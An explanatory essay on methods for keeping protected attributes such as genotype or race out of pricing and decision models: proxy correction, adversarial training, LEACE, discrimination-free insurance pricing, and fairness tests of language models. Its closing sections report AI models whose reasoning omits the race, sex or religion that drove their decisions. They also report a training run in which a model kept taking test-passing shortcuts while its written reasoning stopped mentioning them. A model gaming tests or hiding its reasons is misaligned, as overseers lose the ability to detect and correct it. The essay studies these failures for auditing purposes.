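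Deleting enough columns from the data prevents anyone from inferring the banned attribute, but each deletion also removes legitimate information. When many columns are weak clues to the attribute, an insurer that deletes enough of them may have little left to base prices on.

### Weakening a proxy instead of deleting it

A framework that Sharma published in November 2026 is meant to keep some of that information. A company using the framework first measures an item's *proxy capacity*, or how strongly the item's most revealing values indicate membership in a protected group. It splits the item's values into ranges, such as ten equal-sized bins, and finds the share of people in each range who belong to the group. If the highest share passes a threshold, the item counts as a proxy.

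This identifies values that reveal group membership even when an item's AUC is close to 0.5. One simulated item had an AUC of only 0.52, but 91% of the people in one range of its values belonged to the group, compared with a fifth of people overall.

The company then trains a second model to calculate a correction for each person from the other items, and adds this correction to the flagged item. Training rewards corrections that are small and that lower the proxy capacity. In simulations, every flagged item passed the test after correction. Items that strongly predicted the outcome kept 68–90% of their contribution to the model's accuracy.

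Sharma also tried the method on a model that predicts which Californians earn more than $50,000. People in the census category "some other race" made up about 12% of the sample but at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma, so the test flagged education. Deleting education lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One version of the correction reduced the 29% share to 16% and kept about three-quarters of education's contribution. Adding random noise to education removed almost 90% of its contribution and reduced the share only to 26%.

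Education barely counted as a proxy at the 28% threshold. Under the stricter standard used in the simulations, it would have passed without correction. Upstart, which funded the work, has applied for patents on the method.

A more basic weakness is that the correction depends only on items that the pricing model can also see. A flexible model could in principle work out the correction and subtract it to recover the original item. The data as a whole therefore reveal as much as before, even though the corrected item reveals less on its own.

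### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training changes the model instead of its inputs. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and makes its prediction from that list. The developer adds a second network, the adversary, and trains it to predict the banned attribute from the same list. The developer also trains the main network to do its own task well while making the adversary's predictions worse. If the adversary ends up doing no better than chance, the representation no longer seems to contain the attribute.

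Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that an attribute can seem to have been removed from a model when it hasn't. They trained networks to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, or whether it mentioned another user. During training, the adversary's accuracy at predicting the attribute stayed at around 50%, no better than guessing. But when they froze the network and trained a new attacker with the same design on the same tweets, it predicted the attribute better than chance.

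| Task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversarial training | Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions a user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions a user | Sex | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions a user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The attacker's accuracy rose further, to 59.7%, when Elazar and Goldberg tested the first network on 166,000 new tweets. Larger adversaries, heavier penalties and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed the attribute completely.

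A new attacker may be able to recover the banned attribute from a model even when the adversary used in training could not. This is probably because the representation changes throughout training, so it only has to hide the attribute from the current version of the adversary. A new attacker can train on the finished representation for as long as it needs. An auditor should therefore ignore the adversary's score and train a new attacker on the final model.

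These were small networks, and the race labels were estimated from dialect and location. But in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) found that an attacker could still partly recover protected attributes from language models fine-tuned with a later adversarial method.

### LEACE and linear erasure

Concept erasure edits the representation after training. The best-known method is LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure" (Belrose et al., 2023). It requires a set of representations, each labeled with the person's attribute, and guarantees that no linear model can predict the attribute from the edited representations better than a constant guess. A linear model multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results.

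The guarantee rests on a proof by Belrose and colleagues that linear models can predict group membership no better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average representation. If the averages are equal, any weighted sum of the representation's coordinates also has the same average in each group. Under the usual measures of error, a prediction that varies around that shared average does no better than always predicting the average.

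LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible. If x is a person's representation and m is the average over everyone, the edited version is

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − m).

Here W rescales the numbers so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the part along the directions in which the groups' averages differ (a single direction if there are two groups). W⁺ reverses the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from x.

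Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the language model BERT's representations of short biographies. After erasure, a linear model could predict the person's sex no better than by guessing, while accuracy at predicting their profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the model correctly predicted their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers refitted the profession model to the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158. An insurer that refitted its pricing model after erasure might likewise lose much of the benefit.

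A model can still tell two groups apart when their averages are equal. Suppose one number in the representation is −2 for half of carriers, +2 for the other half and 0 for everyone else. Both groups average 0, so LEACE would leave the number unchanged. A logistic regression would give everyone the same chance of being a carrier, but a model that squared the number would identify every carrier.

### What newer erasure methods achieve

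*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to representations of celebrity photographs from four image models, then tried to recover attributes such as high cheekbones. On new photographs, linear attackers had an average AUC of 0.54–0.55, depending on the image model, while small neural networks reached 0.86–0.90.

He and colleagues also found a problem that affects linear models. A hospital might share representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but want to hide which patients have had a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. In 19,237 X-rays from New Zealand, about 88% of images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without one. The table gives AUCs for the original representations, for LEACE, and for a version of LEACE that equalises the averages separately among patients with and without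 a collapsed lung.

| | Original | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding chest tubes, diagnosis unknown | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Finding chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Finding collapsed lungs, linear model | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Finding collapsed lungs, neural network | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

After LEACE, an attacker could still detect chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis with an AUC of 0.77, so the representations revealed more than the diagnosis. An auditor who compared only overall AUCs could miss this, because the attacker reached 0.80 while the diagnosis alone predicts chest tubes with an AUC of 0.89.

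He and colleagues proved that some such leak is unavoidable if the task and the attribute are related. In the example of the thousand applicants, suppose a risk score is higher by an average of d among people who later claim, and carriers and non-carriers with the same outcome have the same average score. Since 20% of carriers and 5% of non-carriers claim, the average carrier's score is higher by 0.15 × d. LEACE forces the two groups' averages to be equal, so d must be zero, which makes the score useless. Any useful linear score after LEACE must therefore have different averages for carriers and non-carriers with the same outcome.

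Erasing the attribute within each outcome avoids this conflict, but it lets predictions vary with claims. Carriers claim more often, so they would still pay more on average. This method may suit a hospital sharing X-rays, but it would defeat a ban meant to give carriers the same price as everyone else.

Other recent methods aim to stop non-linear attackers as well. Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues, measures dependence by searching for any smooth function of the representation that correlates with the attribute. In principle, this measure is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent. Obliviator reduces it in small steps, rearranging the representation after each one to make the information needed for the task easier to keep. In tests on biographies, it made the representations of men's and women's biographies overlap while keeping professions distinct. Erasure reduced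 accuracy less when the original representations came from more capable language models.

Obliviator is an improvement, but it estimates dependence from a limited sample and assumes that any remaining pattern is smooth, so a better attacker might still find traces of the attribute. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) says that earlier non-linear methods offer limited guarantees. Its own guarantee requires a representation that is independent of the attribute, so it depends on how well training achieves that independence.

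### Filtering the training data

A developer can also choose which records a model learns from, for example by balancing the data so that an attribute is equally common among people with good and bad outcomes. The tweets in Elazar and Goldberg's study were already balanced this way, yet an attacker could identify race from the sentiment network 64.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% when the data were unbalanced. Balancing removes a reason for the model to use race as a shortcut, but the text still contains traces of race.

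Ceccon and colleagues went further and left the disadvantaged group out of the training data entirely. In most of their eight tests, this hardly changed the gap between groups in how often the model recognised people with good outcomes. In the income data, however, the gap between men and women rose from 0.08 to 0.21.

Leaving a group out of the training data can stop a model from learning that the group has different outcomes. If the insurer trained only on the 900 non-carriers, the model would give no weight to the flag from the earlier example, because flagged and unflagged non-carriers claim equally often. The model would predict 5% for everyone, and the insurer could add 1,500 to every price to break even. But the insurer would need everyone's genotype to select the non-carriers, and a genetic ban may forbid it to collect that information.

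### The accuracy that erasure must cost

Even a perfect method would have a cost. Mutual information, written I(A; B), measures in bits how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are independent, and one bit if the first variable settles a fair coin toss. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves that if an output Z reveals nothing about an attribute A, then

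I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A),

where X is the original data and H(X | A) is the uncertainty about the data that remains once the attribute is known. Suppose there are eight equally common types of customer, which takes three bits to describe, and all carriers belong to four of the types and all non-carriers to the other four. Perfect erasure can keep at most two of the three bits.

A similar argument applies to predicting claims. Call the outcome Y. If the permitted data fix the attribute, the information they contain about claims splits into two parts:

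I(X; Y) = I(A; Y) + I(X; Y | A).

The last term is the information the data provide about claims among people with the same attribute. An output independent of the attribute can keep at most that much, so it loses at least I(A; Y).

For the thousand applicants, the gene provides about 0.017 bits of information about who will claim, I(A; Y), or 5% of the total uncertainty. If nothing else predicts claims, an insurer whose output must be independent of the gene has to predict 6.5% for everyone. If smoking also predicts claims and is equally common among carriers and non-carriers, the insurer can keep everything it learns from smoking. The insurer loses less information if the permitted data only partly reveal the gene. If it had only the flag, it would lose about 0.004 bits by ignoring it.

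A genetic ban is meant to cause this loss, because a common price has to ignore the link between genotype and claims. But requiring prices to be fully independent of genotype can also make insurers give up information that a ban on proxy discrimination would let them use. The risky hobby described earlier is not a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, but it is more popular among carriers, so insurers could not simply charge for it if prices had to be independent of genotype.

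### Checking fairness against a guess

Most of these methods need records of the attribute, which many companies lack. American lenders often estimate a borrower's race from surname and address instead. An insurer could similarly estimate who is a carrier and check that its prices are unrelated to the estimate.

*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) shows with a counterexample why this is not enough. Half the population is in group A and half in group B, and everyone has a score between 0 and 1. In group A, 80% of people have scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, and the other 20% have scores from 0.75 to 1. In group B, 60% have scores from 0.5 to 0.75, and 40% from 0.75 to 1. The best guess from the score is that everyone up to 0.5 belongs to A and everyone above 0.5 to B.

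A company now adds 0.3 to the scores of people it guesses are in A and subtracts 0.2 from the rest. Both guessed groups end up with scores spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.8, so the scores are independent of the guess. But only 40% of the real members of A have a score below 0.55, compared with 60% of those of B. The check fails because the wrong guesses are not random, since every member of A whom the company mistakes for B has a high score.

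A company can also miss proxies if it relies on estimates of group membership. Suppose it gives every member of a group a 90% chance of belonging to it and everyone else a 10% chance. If 95% of the people with some value of an item are members, the company will estimate the share at only 86%. Sharma suggests lowering the threshold to allow for this, which works if the errors in the estimates are unrelated to the item. But they are related when a lender tests postcodes using estimates of race based on addresses.

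An estimated probability of membership preserves more information than a yes-or-no guess. Generali Lince and colleagues' method uses this probability and produced smaller gaps in their simulations, but it still needs true labels for training.

### Why a general model is harder to clean

An insurer whose pricing formula has forty inputs can list them all, test how well they jointly predict the banned attribute, and refit the formula after each change.

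A general language model may read a customer's letters, which might name a clinic, a drug or an aunt's operation. The insurer cannot list every such clue in advance. Deleting columns from the insurer's records also does not remove the model's knowledge of what these clues mean, because the model learned that from other people's text before the insurer used it. Anthis and colleagues (2025), whom Sharma cites, argue that a general-purpose language model cannot be "unaware" of a person's group, partly because it can infer the group from what it reads.

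Broad training can make a model encode an attribute it was not trained to predict. Elazar and Goldberg tested DeepMoji, a model trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict their emojis. From its representations, they could identify a writer's race 84.7% of the time, slightly more often than with a network they had trained specifically to predict race.

Erasing knowledge from such a model can also damage its other abilities. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove linear information about parts of speech, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from every layer of several language models. For the smallest LLaMA model, the error in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random information of the same size had no visible effect. Parts of speech are unusually important to language, so removing a narrower concept might do less damage. But a model that checks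 medical claims needs to know which drugs treat breast cancer, and that knowledge also helps it guess who carries a BRCA variant.

The developer would also have to repeat the removal for each banned attribute, using labelled examples of each. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can hide an attribute from every non-linear attacker without damaging the rest of the representation, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose.

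An insurer can avoid part of this problem by using the general model only to fill in a few named fields, such as the condition of a roof, and setting the price with a formula that uses only those fields. It can then test those fields as it would any other inputs. The fields would have to be specific, because a vague one such as "general health" could still include much of what the general model had inferred.

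## Using the banned attribute in training to cancel its effect

Deletion and erasure are meant to keep the banned attribute out of a model. The opposite approach is to include it during training. When an insurer's regression has a column for the gene, the weights on permitted inputs no longer include the gene's effect. The insurer then sets prices as if every applicant had the same average genotype, so the gene itself doesn't affect who pays more.

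### Two steps instead of a deletion

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed this method for cases where the law bans some characteristics and people argue about items that correlate with them, such as postcodes and credit scores. The insurer first fits a regression that includes the gene,

y = c + βx + γa,

using past customers whose carrier status it knows. For a new applicant, it replaces a with ā, the share of carriers in the whole population:

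predicted chance of a claim = c + βx + γā.

The last term is the same for everyone, so the insurer needs no genetic information about the people it is pricing.

In the example of the thousand applicants, a regression without the gene gives the flag a weight of 4.2 percentage points, all of which comes from the flag's correlation with the gene. When the regression includes the gene, the flag's weight is zero and the gene's is 15 points. Everyone's predicted chance of a claim is then 5% + 0.1 × 15%, or 6.5%, and the price returns to 6,500.

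Pope and Sydnor illustrated the method with data from Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services, an American programme that predicts which unemployed people are likely to run out of benefits. They concluded that the method can eliminate proxy effects while keeping more accuracy than a ban on the disputed items would. Prince and Schwarcz also support requiring models that isolate the predictive power of permitted items.

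### The discrimination-free price

Pricing models are often more complicated than a weighted sum. Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich extended the idea to any model in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (2022). Their later paper, *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), sets out three prices. The best-estimate price, μ(x, a), is the expected claim for someone with permitted data x and attribute a. The "unawareness" price is what an insurer charges if it ignores a:

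unawareness price = sum over a of μ(x, a) × P(a | x).

Here P(a | x) is the chance that someone with data x has attribute a. This is how the inference enters the price, because the flag raises the chance that an applicant is a carrier from 10% to 31%. The discrimination-free price replaces that chance with one fixed distribution, P*(a), for everybody:

discrimination-free price = sum over a of μ(x, a) × P*(a).

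The most natural choice for P* is the population distribution, 10% carriers and 90% non-carriers. A flagged applicant then pays 0.1 × 20,000 + 0.9 × 5,000 = 6,500, the same as an unflagged one.

Now suppose that the flag also marks a habit that adds two points of risk for anyone who has it.

| Applicant | Best estimate | Unawareness | Discrimination-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged carrier | 22,000 | 11,615 | 8,500 |
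| Flagged non-carrier | 7,000 | 11,615 | 8,500 |
| Unflagged carrier | 20,000 | 5,405 | 6,500 |
| Unflagged non-carrier | 5,000 | 5,405 | 6,500 |

Under the discrimination-free price, flagged applicants pay 2,000 more than unflagged ones, which is what the habit costs. Under the unawareness price, they pay 6,210 more. If the insurer deleted both the gene and the flag, everyone would pay 7,020, and people without the habit would subsidise those who have it.

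### When premiums stop matching claims

The discrimination-free prices in the table bring in 7.02 million, which equals the expected claims. The two totals match because the habit adds the same two points for carriers and non-carriers.

Suppose instead that the habit doubles risk, to 40% for carriers and 10% for non-carriers. The insurer now expects 90 claims, or 9 million. The discrimination-free price is 13,000 for flagged applicants and 6,500 for the rest, which brings in only 8.19 million. It falls short because the formula treats 10% of flagged applicants as carriers when 31% are, and the habit raises expected claims most for carriers.

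The insurer can correct this by raising every price by about 10%, to 14,286 and 7,143. Choosing a different P*, so that it prices as if 14.3% of applicants were carriers, gives the same two prices in this example. It could instead add 810 to every premium, which would charge flagged applicants less and unflagged applicants more than the 10% increase would. All three corrections cover the claims, so the insurer or its regulator has to decide who should pay for the shortfall.

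Actuaries call a match between total premiums and total claims the balance property. *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing* (2026) cites a 2026 article by Lindholm and Wüthrich on this property. Pope and Sydnor's method has it automatically when the insurer uses ordinary linear regression, because the average prediction equals the claim rate in the training data. But a regression that only adds separate effects can't represent a habit that doubles risk.

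### A test on pretrial release

In *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, Yang and Dobbie (2020) applied Pope and Sydnor's method to pretrial release decisions in New York City. Judges there could set bail only to ensure that defendants returned to court, so the models predicted who would miss a court date. The data covered 264,379 cases from 2008 to 2013, all involving Black or white men whom judges had released.

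Every input, from age to previous convictions, was correlated with race, so deleting the correlated inputs would have left nothing to predict with. Yang and Dobbie instead compared four models by simulating the release of the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk.

| Model | Black share of those released | Share who missed a court date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses race | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Race deleted | 69.5% | 8.38% |
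| Race used in training, then averaged out | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Trained on white defendants only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

For every 10,000 people released, averaging out race instead of deleting it would mean about 90 more Black defendants released and two more missed court dates. The loss in accuracy is tiny, but so is the gain over deleting race, which had already achieved most of the change. At a release rate of 90%, averaging out race raised the Black share of those released by only 0.05 percentage points.

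These data had little proxy effect to cancel. For example, being ten years older lowered the predicted risk by 2.8 points without race in the model and by 2.6 points with it. If an insurer with good proxies for a gene that greatly raises risk used this method, its prices would change much more and its predictions would probably lose more accuracy.

The model trained only on white defendants is like an insurer's model trained only on non-carriers. Its results differ from those of averaging when an input predicts differently in the two groups. Among white defendants, being ten years older lowered the risk by only 1.2 points. Yang and Dobbie see an advantage in this model if police bias has made Black defendants' records less reliable, because it uses only white defendants to estimate what a criminal record predicts, although it still applies that estimate to Black defendants' records.

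### Why groups still pay different averages

Averaging out an attribute does not make the groups' average predictions equal. Yang and Dobbie show this with 50 imaginary Black defendants and 50 imaginary white ones, where 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white ones have a criminal record. If the model uses race, the average predicted risk is 80% for Black defendants and 20% for white ones. If it leaves out race, the averages are 67% and 32%. If race is averaged out, they are 64% and 37%. A gap remains because Black defendants in the example are more likely to have a record, and a record still raises the prediction.

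Yang and Dobbie think the remaining gap is warranted. They accept that discriminatory policing may have produced some of the records, but know of no systematic way to correct for it.

Similarly, carriers in the first insurance table pay an average of 8,100 under the discrimination-free price, while non-carriers pay 6,900. Carriers pay more on average because they are more likely to have the habit, which still raises the price. Someone who thinks insurers should charge for risky habits will accept this difference, but someone who wants the ban to make insurance equally affordable for both groups may not.

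A law could instead require prices to be statistically independent of genotype, but this can lead insurers to infer genotype, which a ban is meant to stop. Generali Lince and colleagues describe Divol and Gaucher's result that, when a model is not given a person's group at prediction time, the most accurate predictions that are independent of the group implicitly infer it from other data. In insurance, this could mean giving discounts to people whose records resemble carriers' records, to offset the extra that carriers pay because of their habits.

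### Flexible models

Averaging removes a proxy effect only if the model has assigned that effect to the banned attribute. Yang and Dobbie discuss an objection by Talia Gillis, who used lasso regression, a method that drops inputs that add little to its predictions. Her model kept race when trained on some samples and dropped it when trained on others. If an insurer's model dropped the gene and kept the flag, the flag's weight would still include some of the gene's effect, and averaging over genotypes would not change the model's predictions.

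Yang and Dobbie reply that the developer can first subtract from each input the part that race predicts, then train the model on what remains. However, if the model also uses the adjusted inputs to make predictions, the insurer would need each applicant's genotype to calculate them. The flag is present in 80% of carriers and 20% of non-carriers, so its adjusted value would be 0.2 for a flagged carrier and 0.8 for a flagged non-carrier. Two applicants with the same permitted data could therefore pay different prices. Forcing the model to keep the gene during training avoids this, though an insurer would still have to check that the model had learned the gene's effect accurately.

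### Which causal routes to allow

So far, the gene has been correlated with the flag but has not caused it. But genes do cause some of the things insurers measure. Researchers draw such relationships as a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects, and then decide which paths from the attribute to the outcome should be allowed to affect the price.

Suppose half of carriers have high blood pressure, compared with a fifth of non-carriers, and the variant causes the difference. High blood pressure adds 10 points to anyone's chance of a claim. The difference in blood pressure therefore accounts for 3 of the 15 points by which carriers' risk is higher. The other 12 come from effects of the variant that the insurer cannot see.

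The discrimination-free price averages out those 12 points but still depends on blood pressure. People with high blood pressure pay 14,200 and everyone else pays 4,200. Carriers pay 9,200 on average and non-carriers 6,200. The 3,000 difference comes from the variant's effect on blood pressure.

If the law also forbids that method, the simplest solution is to ignore blood pressure and charge everyone 6,500. Non-carriers whose blood pressure is high for other reasons then get a discount too. A more precise solution would charge people only for high blood pressure they would have had without the variant. About 20 of the 50 carriers with high blood pressure would have had it anyway, but the insurer cannot tell which 20. Even an average adjustment would require knowing who the carriers are.

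*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) describes a version of the method, developed by Araiza Iturria and colleagues (2024), that separates an attribute's influence by causal route. Machado and colleagues (2025), cited in *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026), study the related question of whether a person's price would have been the same if they had belonged to another group. To answer it, researchers have to estimate what else about the person would have been different.

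These methods can calculate the effect of allowing a route, but someone must still decide whether to allow it. One view is that a genetic ban should protect people only from predictions about illnesses they do not yet have, so insurers may charge more for high blood pressure. Another is that carriers did not choose their blood pressure any more than their genes. Pope and Sydnor's framework also requires such a choice, because its users must classify inputs as socially acceptable, unacceptable or contentious. Yang and Dobbie avoid that classification by removing the proxy effects of race from every input. But they still make a moral choice when they treat as fair whatever an input predicts among people of the same race.

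The graph may also be wrong, and the discrimination-free price isolates an item's own effect on claims only if the graph correctly shows how the causes of claims are related. If the flag's extra two points came from poverty instead of a habit, the formula would still charge flagged people 8,500. A regulator who approved this as a charge for a dangerous choice would be allowing a charge for being poor.

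### Measuring how much proxy discrimination remains

Even if an insurer does not adopt the discrimination-free price, a regulator could use it as a benchmark. According to *Discrimination-insensitive pricing*, Lindholm and colleagues (2026) measure proxy discrimination using the variance of prices, a standard measure of their spread.

A simple measure of this kind would take the difference between each person's actual price and their discrimination-free price, then divide the variance of those differences by the variance of the actual prices. For the habit that adds two points, this measure is about 46% for the unawareness price and zero for the discrimination-free price. The 46% is lower than the borrowed share of the price gap, 68% (4,210 out of 6,210), because variance squares the differences. A regulator that set a limit would need to specify which measure it meant.

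*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* also proposes a method that changes the probabilities from which the insurer calculates prices but keeps the insurer's usual pricing rule. When there are several protected characteristics, the method combines the solutions using a barycentre, a kind of average of probability distributions.

### Who can hold the forbidden data

All these methods need some people's genotypes to estimate the gene's effect, and a law that bars insurers from obtaining genetic information may make collecting them illegal. Yang and Dobbie describe the same obstacle in American lending, where a federal rule called Regulation B generally stops lenders from asking about a borrower's race. They argue that lenders can't eliminate racial proxy effects without data on race.

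Relaxing such a rule is more troubling for genotypes. An insurer that collects them for training could leak them or use them for something else. People who distrust insurers might also avoid genetic tests if they expected to have to share their results, one of the harms the ban is meant to prevent.

The insurer could collect genotypes from only a sample of volunteers, since it does not need them when it sets prices. But the sample would have to be large. Among the thousand applicants, only 20 carriers have no flag, and they make about four claims. If the insurer estimated their claim rate separately, the estimate would typically be off by about nine percentage points, which would move the price for unflagged applicants by about 900. Variants rarer than this one would require far more volunteers.

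An outside body could calculate the correction instead. In the linear case, the calculation requires only the gene's effect on claims and how much more common the gene is among flagged people. A medical research database might supply both numbers, and the insurer could subtract the resulting 4.2 points without holding anyone's genotype. This would work only if the database recorded the same flag and its participants resembled the insurer's customers.

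Insurers could also collect deliberately unreliable answers. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* adapts the method to attributes that have been disguised to protect privacy. Suppose a device reports each applicant's carrier status correctly with 75% probability and reverses it otherwise. It would report about 300 of the thousand applicants as carriers, of whom about 75 would actually be carriers. Because the insurer knows the error rate, it can estimate the true share of 10% and, with enough records, the gene's effect. However, someone reported as a carrier has a 25% chance of being one, up from 10%, so a strict law might still treat the report as genetic information.

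Even where a company is allowed to hold the data, using it in training can be legally risky. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warn that American courts may treat race-based fairness corrections as "algorithmic affirmative action" and strike them down. Yang and Dobbie believe their methods should survive because they use race only in training, so two people who differ only in race get the same prediction.

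### Adverse selection returns

If the method works, it restores the common price, which again risks driving away low-risk buyers. Suppose non-carriers know their status and will pay at most 6,200. Removing the part of the flag's effect that comes from its correlation with carrier status then drives out the 720 unflagged non-carriers who would have stayed at 5,405, and carriers have to pay 20,000. The prices would no longer reflect any genetic inference, but carriers would not save any money.

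A regulator might therefore allow part of the proxy effect. *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (2026) presents fairness in pricing as a continuum, and an intermediate price could help in the example. If unflagged applicants paid 6,200, the 720 non-carriers among them would just be willing to stay. The extra money from unflagged applicants would lower the price for the 80 flagged carriers from 20,000 to about 12,650, although the 180 flagged non-carriers would still leave. To set such a price, the regulator would need to know how much non-carriers will pay and stop rival insurers from offering unflagged people a price of 5,405.

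Insurers would also have a reason to avoid flagged customers. At a common price of 6,500, an insurer expects to lose 3,115 on each flagged customer and gain 1,095 on each unflagged one, if everyone buys. Prince and Schwarcz describe how American health insurers, after the Affordable Care Act limited what they could use in pricing, may have designed benefits that were unattractive to high-risk people and aimed their marketing at healthier ones. One insurer used a square-dancing event to attract healthy older customers. A rule that covers only the pricing model would still let an insurer use the flag to decide who sees its advertisements.

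## Telling a language model not to reason from something

The corrections in the last two sections suit a pricing model that an insurer can refit. But an insurer might give a general language model an applicant's whole file, including letters and doctors' notes, and ask it what to charge. If another company trained the model, the insurer can do little more than write an instruction such as "ignore genetic information".

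Telling a language model not to reason from X is ambiguous. It could mean *do not mention X*, either in the answer or in the reasoning that many models write out first (their chain of thought). It could mean *do not think about X*, which limits the calculations inside the model. Or it could mean *do not let X change the answer*. A model can obey one of these rules and break another. For example, it might never mention a woman's BRCA result but still charge her more because of it, or it might write that the result is irrelevant and charge her the usual price.

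| Rule | Evidence of a breach | What a tester can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Do not mention X | A reference to X in the reasoning or the answer | Use of X that the model does not write down |
| Do not think about X | Signs of X in the model's internal activity | Whether those signs affect the answer |
| Do not let X change the answer | Different answers to files that differ only in X and its traces | Traces of X that the tester left unchanged |

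The comparison in the last row is a *counterfactual test*. The tester makes two versions of a file that differ only in X and whatever reveals X, gives both to the model, and compares the answers.

### Instructions against bias in hiring

The best evidence on whether instructions work comes from hiring, where testers can signal race or sex by changing little more than the name on a résumé. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used 111 real résumés from people in information technology and asked language models whether to interview the applicants. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

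The warnings seemed to work with a plain description of the task. Interview rates for Black and White applicants differed by about 2 percentage points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added Meta's name, its location and text from its careers page. The gap rose from 2 to 11 points for Mistral Small 24B. It was 6 to 9 points for three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, when they answered only yes or no.

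Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This test used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. So an instruction that works in one setting can fail after a change unrelated to race.

The gaps favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men, and they also appeared with details from General Motors and Palantir. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity caused the gaps, but removing those statements made little difference. A gap that favours Black applicants still breaks a rule that race must not change the answer.

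Two studies from 2026 partly support these results. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same collection of résumés, paired with a job description. It found gaps favouring women in five models and gaps favouring applicants with Black-sounding names in five. The gaps were smaller, about 3 to 5 points, perhaps because all the models reasoned before answering.

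*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 models, using more than 24,000 pairs of applications for each. Among OpenAI's models, one from 2023 favoured White applicants by 2.12 points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no significant gap. All the other models from 2024 onwards showed no significant gap or favoured Black applicants by at most about 3 points. Newer models may have improved, but the models in the earlier study also looked fair until the prompt included details about a company.

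A model can also pass a test on one decision and fail on another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but recommended paying her less. Similarly, an insurer that tested only whether its model accepted carriers could miss higher premiums or exclusion clauses for them.

### Biases that the written reasoning leaves out

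Reading the models' reasoning may not reveal such biases. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for words about race and sex, and had another model read them. They found no mention of either, even in settings with significant gaps. When they examined Claude 4 Sonnet using its built-in reasoning, changing the applicant's apparent race or sex changed the decision on 63 résumés, but they found no acknowledgment of this in its reasoning.

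Arcuschin and colleagues built an automated search for this kind of bias. One language model reads a few files and suggests attributes that might matter. Another writes versions of each file with and without the attribute, and the model being tested decides on both. The search reports an attribute if it shifts decisions significantly in one direction and the tested model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision changed.

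In one test, researchers added a sentence about religion to loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same level of debt as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Each explanation would look reasonable on its own.

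To test the search, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply certain biases secretly, and the search found 85% of them. It will miss any attribute that nobody thinks to suggest. Its 30% threshold was their choice, though they report that the results are not very sensitive to it.

A reference to X in the reasoning does not prove that X affected the decision either. Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on applicants' likely ethnicity, and in loan cases it sometimes added that this was irrelevant. An auditor who treated every such comment as a violation would penalise the model that was most open about what it had noticed. The auditor can still use the comments to decide which attributes to test.

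### Penalising what a model writes

Training a model not to mention something can make its behaviour harder to check. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of scoring well without doing the task properly, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing the bug.

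According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61% during training, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, would become 126, about 46 of them unmentioned. Mentioned shortcuts would fall only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would think the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though unmentioned shortcuts had roughly quadrupled.

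This run was small and did not contribute to any released model. But in a similar run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

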